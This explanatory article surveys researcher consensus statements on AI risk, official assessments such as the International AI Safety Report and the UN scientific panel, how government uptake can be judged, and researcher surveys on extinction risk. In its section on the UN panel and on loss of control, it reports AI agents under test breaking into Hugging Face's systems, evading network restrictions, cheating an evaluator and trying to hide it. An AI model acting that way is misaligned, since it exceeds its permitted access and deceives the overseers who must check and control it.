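# Researcher consensus statements on AI risk and their uptake by governments

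## Researcher statements, official assessments and what counts as uptake

Since 2023, researchers who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) have published a series of joint warnings about the severe harm it could do. Over the same period, governments have commissioned reviews of the evidence on those harms and signed joint declarations about them. Many of the same people were involved in the warnings, reviews and declarations, so the texts are easy to confuse. Anyone who wants to know what governments did with the researchers' warnings has to distinguish between them.

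On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No government had asked for the statement, and it included no evidence or list of measures.

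The second text began five months later, at the UK-hosted AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. On 2 November the British government commissioned Bengio to chair a report on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI models. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) records that 29 countries and the European Union agreed to support the work. The writers were to summarise existing research without making policy recommendations, whereas in May Bengio had joined others in naming a global priority.

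### Three kinds of text

The sentence of May 2023 is a consensus statement, a text on AI risk that researchers agree and sign in their own names, without a mandate from governments to assess the evidence. The report that Bengio chairs is an official assessment, a review of the scientific evidence, commissioned by governments or the United Nations. A government declaration is a text that states or their leaders sign. The participants at Bletchley Park issued one, the Bletchley Declaration, on 1 November 2023, and the UK government presented the commissioned report alongside it.

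| | Consensus statement | Official assessment | Government declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who mandates it | Nobody; the organisers act on their own initiative | Governments or the United Nations | The states that sign it |
| Who writes it | Researchers and the organisations that convene them | Experts working under a chair or as appointed members | Officials and diplomats |
| Who may sign | Individuals who agree with the wording | Nobody signs; named experts answer for the content | States or their leaders |
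| Policy recommendations | Allowed | Excluded by the mandate | Allowed, often as commitments |

The organisers of a researcher statement can settle the wording first and then look for people who agree with it, so those who disagree do not appear. An official assessment starts with a group of people, who then have to find wording they can share. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said at a United Nations briefing in July 2026 that forty scientists who must agree "don't drift toward the most alarming claim", and called what they had produced "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". An assessment may therefore be milder than a statement even when the same scientists worked on both, and the milder wording does not prove that they have changed their minds.

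An assessment is called "official" only because of its mandate. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the latest edition of the report commissioned at Bletchley does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, or even those of its chair. The UN's panel attaches a similar disclaimer to its work. A government can pay for an assessment, launch it with a minister's foreword and still be free to disregard its findings.

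The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety, is hard to classify as either a researcher statement or an official assessment. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, credit Singapore with organising the meeting that produced it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, has a seat on the steering committee and supplies part of the secretariat. But the more than 100 contributors give their views in their individual capacities, and they describe the result as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". It is best treated as a consensus statement hosted by a government. If a Singaporean minister quotes it, that is weaker evidence of influence than a quotation from a government that had no part in it, because Singapore's government helped to bring it about.

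### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report*, as it is now called, was commissioned by the UK in November 2023. The AI Safety Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, said the report was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, has provided the report's secretariat.

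An interim version came out in May 2024 under an earlier title, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The UK government called it one of the key commitments from Bletchley Park. The first full report followed on 29 January 2025, according to a UK government letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. Two shorter "Key Updates" appeared before the next full edition. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), came out in November 2025 and covered technical safeguards and risk management. The number of AI companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled that year, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, but it remained uncertain whether the frameworks worked in practice. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) dates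 the second full report to 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India.

Governments have a limited role in the process. They nominate an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. The UK government's procedural notice, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), commits the writers to acknowledging where and why experts disagree and allows dissenting views in the text. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues say that the panel gives only technical feedback and that the writing team has full discretion over the content. The United States was among the countries that agreed in 2023 to support the report, but the 2026 edition does not list it among the governments that nominated advisers, which include China and the United Kingdom.

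The report's scope has also narrowed. The 2025 edition dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. The 2026 edition concentrates on what it calls emerging risks, which arise at the leading edge of AI capabilities, partly to complement the wider remit of the UN's panel. It aims to help policymakers with an "evidence dilemma": if they act early, they may lock in measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Consensus statements are one answer to that dilemma, since their signatories ask for action before the evidence is complete. The report leaves the choice to governments.

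### The UN Scientific Panel

The second official assessment comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the Panel's size at 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. The Panel must give the Assembly one summary report a year and may also issue shorter thematic briefs, but it may not cover military AI.

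The easy agreement of 2025 had ended by the time the panel's members were appointed. In February 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote on the proposed members, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Newsday reported the result as 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

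Bengio and Ressa became the first co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, so Bengio now leads both official assessments. The Panel's members wrote a preliminary report in about a month and a half and released it on 1 July 2026. Days later, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN forum that receives the Panel's work. The Panel (2026) warned in the report that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and methods for managing their risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The members describe the text as a broad consensus that no member has to endorse in every detail. The next annual report is due for the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

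The report contains no policy recommendations, and journalists at the launch pressed the co-chairs on this. One asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before their release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the work and damage the Panel's ability to supply evidence. Ressa said that leaving them out made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, write that the co-chairs "deliberately declined" to recommend policy. This slightly overstates the co-chairs' role, because the General Assembly had already required reports that were "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel's silence on a proposed ban or licensing scheme therefore cannot count as a scientific verdict against one. The political appeal at the launch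 came from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who told governments "do not wait".

The Panel has drawn criticism even though it refrains from making recommendations. On 21 September 2026 it published its first thematic brief, on an incident that summer in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is an AI system that plans and uses tools to pursue a goal.) Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the Panel presented the breach mainly as a failure of alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intend. They argue that it was a failure of corporate oversight, and that the Panel's framing steers readers towards technical fixes and away from holding companies liable. They also criticise the Panel for a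 lack of transparency.

They are right that the choice of case and framing can favour some remedies before anyone recommends one. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did not leave out the company's part. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the Panel's brief, says the "immediate lesson" of the incident is that basic cybersecurity practices had not received the attention they needed. The Panel's graver concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do.

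### Frontier AI, loss of control and recursive self-improvement

Most of the warnings concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can perform a wide variety of tasks, from writing code to answering medical questions. A model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 would not count as it now. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess such models. This is probably one reason governments turn to outside researchers.

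Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses a slightly wider definition, under which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. A system could meet that definition even if people later regained control of it. The Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that in the breach at Hugging Face, the agents got around network restrictions, communicated across test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. People did stop the activity, and the Panel treats the episode as a warning about one route to losing control. It gives no probability or date for a severe case.

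Recursive self-improvement, or automated AI research, is AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. The fear is that each generation could help build the next one faster, until people no longer have time to check what they are building. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still treated this as hypothetical, writing that progress up to 2030 might accelerate dramatically if AI systems began to speed up AI research. By July, that framing already seemed out of date, as Casper and Mindermann reported that developers were using AI to automate major parts of their own safety and oversight work.

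### Five grades of uptake

Uptake is what a government does with a consensus statement. It has five grades, each with its own test:

- Cited: an official text or speech names the statement or quotes it.
- Echoed: an official text repeats the statement's wording or demand without naming it.
- Acted on: a government takes a measure that the signatories asked for, and there is evidence connecting the two.
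- Refused: a government publicly rejects what the signatories asked for.
- Ignored: a search of the official record, described openly enough for others to repeat it, finds no response.

These grades of uptake are not successive stages, since a minister can cite a statement and refuse its demand in the same speech. Citation is the easiest grade to establish and may mean the least, because a government can quote a warning without committing to anything. Identifying an echo takes more care, because two texts can share a phrase that both took from a third. A finding that a government ignored a statement depends on how thorough the search was, and a search of public documents will not find private briefings.

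The grades suit statements better than they suit official assessments. A government can cite an assessment or dispute its findings, but if the experts recommended nothing, it has no measure to adopt or reject. For example, the United States voted against the UN Panel itself in February 2026, before the panel's members had published any findings.

"Acted on" is the hardest grade to prove because it includes a claim about cause, and the same events may move both researchers and governments. The order of dates is consistent with the one-sentence statement of May 2023 having led the British government to commission its report that November, and Bengio's name is on both texts. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the chatbot reached 100 million users in two months, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. That could have alarmed both scientists and ministers,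 and the British government might have called its summit and ordered its report even if nobody had signed a statement.

The overlap in personnel does not prove uptake either. Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell both signed the sentence and later served as senior advisers to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. Their presence is good evidence that the people running the assessment valued their advice, but a government can seek a scientist's advice without having read any statement. When the UK government announced Bengio's appointment, it introduced him as a Turing Award winner and a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, and did not mention the sentence he had signed in May.

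Better evidence would be a minister's account of why a measure came about, or minutes and drafts in which officials worked from the statement. Without either, influence is easier to trace when the statement made a precise demand. Almost any policy on AI could pass as a response to a call for a "global priority", but adopting an unusual threshold or a named institution soon after researchers proposed it is stronger evidence of influence. Dates alone can only rule influence out, as when a government had settled on a measure before the statement appeared. The breach at Hugging Face in 2026 again made influence hard to trace. A government that tightened its rules on testing AI agents that autumn could have been reacting to the breach, to the UN Panel's brief about it or to a researchers' statement from the same summer, and quite possibly to all three.

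## What the statements say and ask for

The requests in these statements, made over three and a half years, range from a six-month halt in training to treating AI risk as a global priority. A government's response can only be judged against the specific request it received. Seven texts matter most. The first, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called for the six-month halt. It was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a US-based non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of AI. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In May 2024, the journal *Science* published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which set out a plan for research and regulation. Its 25 authors include Bengio and Hinton.

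In September 2025 two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. A red line is an AI behaviour or use that governments would prohibit everywhere. In October the Future of Life Institute followed with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which concerns AI that would far outperform people at essentially all mental work. Employees of the leading AI companies issued *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. The latest text, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026*, concerns recursive self-improvement (RSI). AI Safety Connect published it with CeSIA and The Future Society during the UN General Assembly in September 2026.

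| Statement | Organiser | Signers and checks | Central claim | Request | Addressee and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | 31,810 people; open sign-up, with tighter checks after false names appeared | Labs are racing to build systems that nobody can reliably control | Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | AI labs, then governments if labs fail to act; immediately |
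| Extinction statement, 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | AI scientists, company heads, other academics; email or personal confirmation | AI carries a risk of human extinction | Make reducing that risk a global priority | Nobody named; no deadline |
| "Managing extreme AI risks", May 2024 | The authors, in *Science* | 25 authors, mostly academics | Society is not preparing for rapid progress in AI | Put a third of AI research budgets into safety; strengthen government oversight | Companies, public funders and governments; no single deadline |
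| Red Lines call, September 2025 | CeSIA and The Future Society | Over 300 prominent people and 90 organisations; staff review and confirmation email | Human control will become harder to keep, and time is short | An enforceable international agreement on red lines | Governments; end of 2026 |
| Superintelligence statement, 22 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Over 700 at launch, tens of thousands since; open sign-up | A rush to superintelligence threatens livelihoods, freedoms and possibly survival | Prohibit its development until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Nobody named; no deadline |
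| Pacing the Frontier, 28 July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | 1,134 on launch day, 1,324 by early August; some anonymous | Automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control it | Support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development | US government; no deadline |
| Statement on recursive self-improvement, 24 September 2026 | CeSIA, The Future Society, AI Safety Connect | 22 organisations and 9 individuals by 28 September; online form | Self-improving AI would outpace institutions even further | Limit it until it is safe, under a common threshold with independent verification | Governments; open negotiations now |

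### Who signed, and how the organisers checked

The numbers of signers measure different things. Anyone could sign the pause letter, and after somebody shared the embargoed text on social media, people maliciously added the names of others who had not signed. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), dated 31 March, staff wrote that they had improved the process and that the names at the top of the list were genuine, but they gave no such assurance about the rest. By then they counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors, whereas two days earlier Fortune (2023) had put the whole list at just over 1,100. The letter's date is also unsettled. The institute's page gives 22 March, while Mila, in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), dates the signature of Bengio, its founder, to 29 March.

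The Center for AI Safety confirmed its signatories by email or in person and advertised their standing in a press release, which listed the people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI and deep learning, the scientists behind every version of GPT, and professors who study pandemics and nuclear technology. The organisers of the Red Lines call are stricter, inviting only people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement" and reviewing every submission before publishing it. This helps explain why their list is much shorter than the pause letter's.

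Some of the Red Lines signatories hold public office, including two members of the European Parliament, a vice-president of Italy's Chamber of Deputies and Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote the state's AI safety legislation. If one of them quotes the call in a debate, that is poor evidence that researchers have persuaded a legislature, because the speaker had already endorsed it.

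*Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (AFP, 2025) reported more than 700 signers on the day the superintelligence statement came out. The Future of Life Institute's pages have since shown totals of 71,390 and 134,015. The lower figure includes 5,000 names from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Neither total separates researchers from other signers, so neither measures scientific opinion.

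*Pacing the Frontier* has the most clearly defined pool of signers, since all of them identify themselves as employees of frontier AI companies. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 signers on launch day. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that evening, which has 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. Of these, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By early August, the programmer Simon Willison was quoting a total of 1,324.

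Outsiders cannot check anonymous entries, though anonymity may have let junior staff sign who otherwise would not have. Not all the signers are researchers. Chief scientists head the list, but it also includes recruiters, salespeople and a content producer. It still makes sense to treat the text as a researchers' statement, because its most prominent signers do or direct the research it concerns, but calling it the view of 1,300 AI scientists would be an overstatement.

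### Asking for priority and asking for six months

The extinction statement and the pause letter appeared within ten weeks of each other, and Bengio signed both, but the two warnings are very different.

The signatories of the extinction statement asked only that reducing the risk be made a priority. DW, in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), noted that they did not specify the risks, say how severe these were, propose a way to reduce them or make anyone responsible. The organisers kept the statement short deliberately. They wrote in a preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct text might overcome this. They also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took such risks seriously. A belief is common knowledge when people hold it, know that the others hold it, and know that the others know this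 too. A scientist who fears extinction may keep quiet to avoid looking foolish, and a list of eminent signatories reduces that fear of embarrassment.

Signatories of the pause letter called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also called for new regulators, tracking of powerful systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks, auditing, liability for harm, public money for safety research and institutions to cope with economic disruption.

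The letter's specific request made it harder to sign for the people it was aimed at. Fortune reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when it came out. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement. It asked nothing of their companies, which was probably part of its appeal. Despite its broad wording, no leader at Meta signed it, and neither did Yann LeCun, the Meta scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

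A precise request can still attract many signatures. The pause letter collected more than 31,000, because anyone who approved could add a name. But it lost the agreement of people who would have had to pause their own work. Their agreement is more informative to a government, because a company head who endorses a warning about the company's own product is making an admission, while one more member of the public on an open list adds very little.

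The letter also did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". When asked about this, staff at the Future of Life Institute said that the total computation used in training is a good proxy for power and that a pause could apply above some threshold, but they did not propose a number. They conceded that the wider reforms would take longer than six months, but hoped a pause would help channel political will towards them. They also acknowledged that not every signatory agreed with the whole text. The staff had written it in consultation with Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations, and the other signatories first saw it when they were asked to sign.

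Later organisers mixed the two approaches. The Red Lines call sets a firm date but does not specify what should be prohibited. Its organisers state that they do not endorse any specific red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Their examples include AI control of nuclear launches, manipulative chatbots for children, and systems that copy themselves without permission. Chinese and Western scientists had already proposed the limit on self-copying at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. Signatories can therefore agree that there should be prohibitions without agreeing on what to prohibit. One may worry chiefly about autonomous weapons, for example, and another about self-replication.

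The superintelligence statement names a specific measure, a prohibition, but its backers described it in incompatible ways at its launch. In the launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, which the institute's site now dates to March 2026, Hardin (2026) quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that experts want to ban superintelligence. Hardin also quotes Russell, who signed the statement, as saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and amounts to a demand for adequate safety measures. The release and the statement also define superintelligence differently. Hardin describes AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, whereas the statement's preamble has "essentially all". A legislator drafting the prohibition would have to choose between them, and a prohibition based on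 the "most" definition would take effect much sooner.

### What *Pacing the Frontier* left open

The trade-off is easiest to see in *Pacing the Frontier*, because supporters and critics discussed it openly. The signatories say that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone can understand or control. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

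In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) thought the wording masterful. It separates preparing to intervene from intervening, uses "pacing" where earlier campaigners had said "pause" or "shutdown", and does not spell out the threat to human survival. People who supported getting ready could sign even if they thought a slowdown premature or doubted the worst predictions. On this view, the organisers got about as much content as they could without losing important signatories.

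The signers' own comments support that reading. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that to survive "we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Vie McCoy signed but said that stopping was the wrong course. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban might soon be needed. Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, did not know whether or when slowing down would be necessary. All four could honestly accept a sentence about tools, but at least one of them would have rejected a sentence about when to use them.

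Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards superintelligence as an extreme danger, objected to the ambiguity of the phrase about buying time to "address emerging risks". He argued that readers would think of incidents already in the news, such as models breaking out of test environments, while many signatories had in mind machines that could replace humanity. thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it as the way to get signatures.

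Soares has the stronger argument when it comes to governments. If officials take the phrase in its milder sense, they can respond with better computer security and believe they have dealt with the warning. The signatories who fear extinction would disagree, but they could not prove their point from the text they signed. The press had already begun to interpret the ambiguous wording in its own way. Stan's headline described AI insiders as asking Washington "for a way to slow AI down", and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, wrote of a slowdown plan but called the language careful and slightly vague.

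### How vague requests make uptake easy to claim

The pause letter is a good test of uptake because its signatories specified who should do what, and by when. A six-month pause starting on 29 March 2023 would have lasted until the end of September. The pause had to be public, so any lab taking part would have had to announce it, and nobody needed to see inside a lab to check. Semafor, in *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025), reported that Silicon Valley did not heed the call.

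It is harder to judge whether a government has met the extinction statement's call for priority. The statement places AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so one could compare what a government spends on each, how many officials work on each and what treaties it has signed. By that standard, a single summit would be a weak response. But the signatories never said they meant the comparison so literally, and a government could read it more loosely without misquoting them.

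The pause letter's longer list of demands was specific enough to check, but many of the demands were already under discussion, which makes the letter's influence hard to judge. The European Union had drafted its AI law before the letter appeared, and by May 2023 officials expected the law to come into force by 2026. A new European regulator would match the letter's first demand without being a result of the letter.

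Organisers have an interest in being generous when they assess their statements' influence. Within days of the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's staff wrote that UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, had used it to press member states for faster progress on their AI ethics principles. Those principles date from 2021 and have nothing to do with halting the training of large models. UNESCO may well have found the letter useful, but used it to support its own demand.

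The Red Lines organisers also count America's AI Action Plan as a sign that red lines are gaining support, because the plan calls for a system of evaluations that governments could later use to set thresholds. But an evaluation only measures what a model can do, and a government could test every new model thoroughly without prohibiting any of them.

The Red Lines deadline can be read in two ways. The signed text asks governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, with the red lines operational and robust enforcement in place. Further down the page, the organisers suggest that by the same date the UN General Assembly might begin work on a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states might start treaty talks. Under the second reading, governments could meet the deadline by agreeing to start talking. The signed text is the fairer standard, particularly because the organisers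 warn that their explanations may not reflect every signatory's views.

*Pacing the Frontier* sets no deadline, so a government that has done nothing can always say it has not acted yet. The request also builds on "work already underway" to monitor new models. According to Nolan, the Trump administration had spent the previous two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier systems. An official could present merely continuing to do so as support for the statement. To meet the request, a measure would have to be international and target the speed of automated AI research, and checking finished models before release does not by itself meet either condition.

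Vagueness matters less if a statement aims to create common knowledge. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi defended the superintelligence statement on the grounds that people can usefully establish that they oppose a dangerous course without asking for a particular policy. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. The argument is sound, but by this standard a statement could succeed completely among researchers without changing what any government does.

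### From a pause to tools for pacing

Between 2023 and 2026 the statements moved from naming a danger towards asking for specific tools, though not steadily. The first letter was in some ways the most demanding of the seven. The next statement was a single sentence, and later ones gradually became more detailed. The *Science* paper paired its warning with proposals for a research budget and a programme of government oversight, and the Red Lines call added a date.

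By 2026 the demand for an immediate halt had given way to a demand for the means of slowing down. This request is in one sense smaller, since no company has to stop work, but it is also more practical. The pause letter called for a verifiable pause but did not explain how anyone would verify one. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* start by acknowledging that the world lacks the tools to do so.

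The September statement on recursive self-improvement gives the most detail about institutions. Its signatories want an independent authority that can make developers show that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, including systems used only inside the company. Covering internal systems matters because an AI system could automate research inside a company for months before the public saw it. The signatories also want auditors to set the scope of their own tests and be free to publish the results. They say companies should report serious incidents quickly, and governments should be able to respond together, with shutdown mechanisms if necessary.

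AI Safety Connect and its partners note that companies now set and judge their own limits on recursive self-improvement. They ask governments to turn these limits into a common threshold but do not say where it should lie, although this is the central point. The pause letter also made a threshold essential without defining it. The signatories of the AI Safety Connect statement mention the Red Lines call's deadline of the end of 2026, but instead of repeating it, they ask for negotiations to open "now".

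The statements also changed in whom they addressed. The March 2023 appeal was addressed to the labs, and to governments only if the labs did not act. The extinction statement was addressed to no one. By July 2026, company employees were appealing to a single named government because, they said, their employers could not slow down alone. The response to that appeal is easier to trace because there is only one official record to search.

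The signatories have shifted from academics and executives to company staff, but by less than it may appear. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed both the extinction statement and *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the Red Lines call ten months before the employees' statement. Some of the change came from academics taking jobs in industry. The security researcher Dawn Song, for example, appears on the Red Lines list as a Berkeley professor and on the 2026 list as a vice-president at Meta.

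*Pacing the Frontier* is new in the number of ordinary employees who signed it and in having their companies' approval, with endorsements from both OpenAI and Anthropic. These employees are the people best placed to know how close automated research is, but their employers might also gain from a rule that restrained every competitor equally. The statement openly acknowledges competitive pressure, but readers have to judge for themselves how far concern about the risks coincides with commercial interest.

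OpenAI's position had changed less than its employees' signatures might suggest. The pause letter quoted the company as saying that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and replied, "That point is now." OpenAI used similar wording in July 2026, when it wrote in the endorsement that thezvi reproduces that the world would need to pace AI progress "at some point in the future".

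### Researchers' statements and wider campaigns

Some declarations on AI draw their authority mainly from the number or variety of their endorsers rather than from expertise. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is the clearest case. Its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and campaign groups such as Public Citizen and Pause AI. They want people to stay in charge of AI. Unions and churches can speak for their members' jobs and beliefs, and a government may have good reason to listen to them, but a response to these organised constituents is not evidence that the government took up a scientific warning.

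Researchers' statements are hard to separate from those of political coalitions because the same organisers work on both. The Future of Life Institute ran the pause letter, then launched the superintelligence statement, and later endorsed the Pro-Human declaration. The superintelligence statement has features of both kinds. Its signatories include Bengio, Hinton and Russell, but also Prince Harry, the musician will.i.am, evangelical leaders, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. A politician who cites the statement because Bannon signed it is responding to a political coalition, so a citation should count as uptake of researchers' advice only where officials refer to the scientists or their argument.

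The statement on recursive self-improvement is also a borderline case of a researcher statement. Its organisers call it a civil society statement, and by 28 September more than twice as many organisations as individuals had signed it. Company researchers had raised the same subject in July, but the statement's authority comes mainly from advocacy groups. Its signatories welcome a government declaration on the same theme, a call for human control of AI that more than 27 heads of state and government had signed earlier that week. The statement therefore did not prompt that declaration.

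## Do the statements speak for researchers, and do they change opinions?

A list of signatures doesn't show what share of a field agrees with a statement. Organisers publish the names of the people who signed, but not how many they approached, how many declined or how many never heard of the text. A thousand signatories could be most of a field or a small part of it.

People who select themselves can hold views far from those of the wider group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard began, attendees' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad was around 50%. Among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, the median was 5%. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime, but much of the gap probably exists because worried people are more likely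 to attend.

A survey is the obvious check on a petition, because a researcher who thinks the danger is negligible can say so.

### What researchers answered in 2023

The best-known survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They offered $50 for taking part and described the topic vaguely to avoid attracting people with a particular concern. In October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, 2,778 researchers replied, or 15% of those with working addresses.

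Each researcher received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random:

| Probability the researcher had to estimate | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

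The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. The median in the second row is twice that in the first, but it should be no higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The researchers were making rough guesses, and a change in the question's wording could change their answers.

A separate question covered the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Of the respondents, 68.3% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

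Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the survey questions and declined to take part. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that some questions required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything. The question about long-run effects did require this, but the three in the table did not. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she does not usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply.

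AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to the charge that worried researchers were overrepresented in the survey. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit in protest at the questions on extinction. More importantly, respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, which is good evidence that campaigners did not produce the overall median.

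The survey is weaker evidence about the share of researchers who are seriously worried. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave extinction-level outcomes at least a 10% chance. If such people were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, a 40% share of respondents would correspond to only 25% of the field. Nobody knows the true ratio of response rates, and because 85% of recipients did not reply, a moderate bias is hard to exclude.

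The survey is also three years old. Its respondents thought it would take about 19 years, until the 2040s, before AI could research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic was producing 80% of its code with its own AI tool. Writing code is not the same as writing a paper, but the respondents made their forecast before AI was used this heavily for coding. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 and described the results in its FAQ as "coming soon".

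### Newer surveys and a different question

The largest recent survey seems at first to contradict this. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers and found that only about 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. Malicious use came first at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. The researchers were also more optimistic than the public, and 87% thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks.

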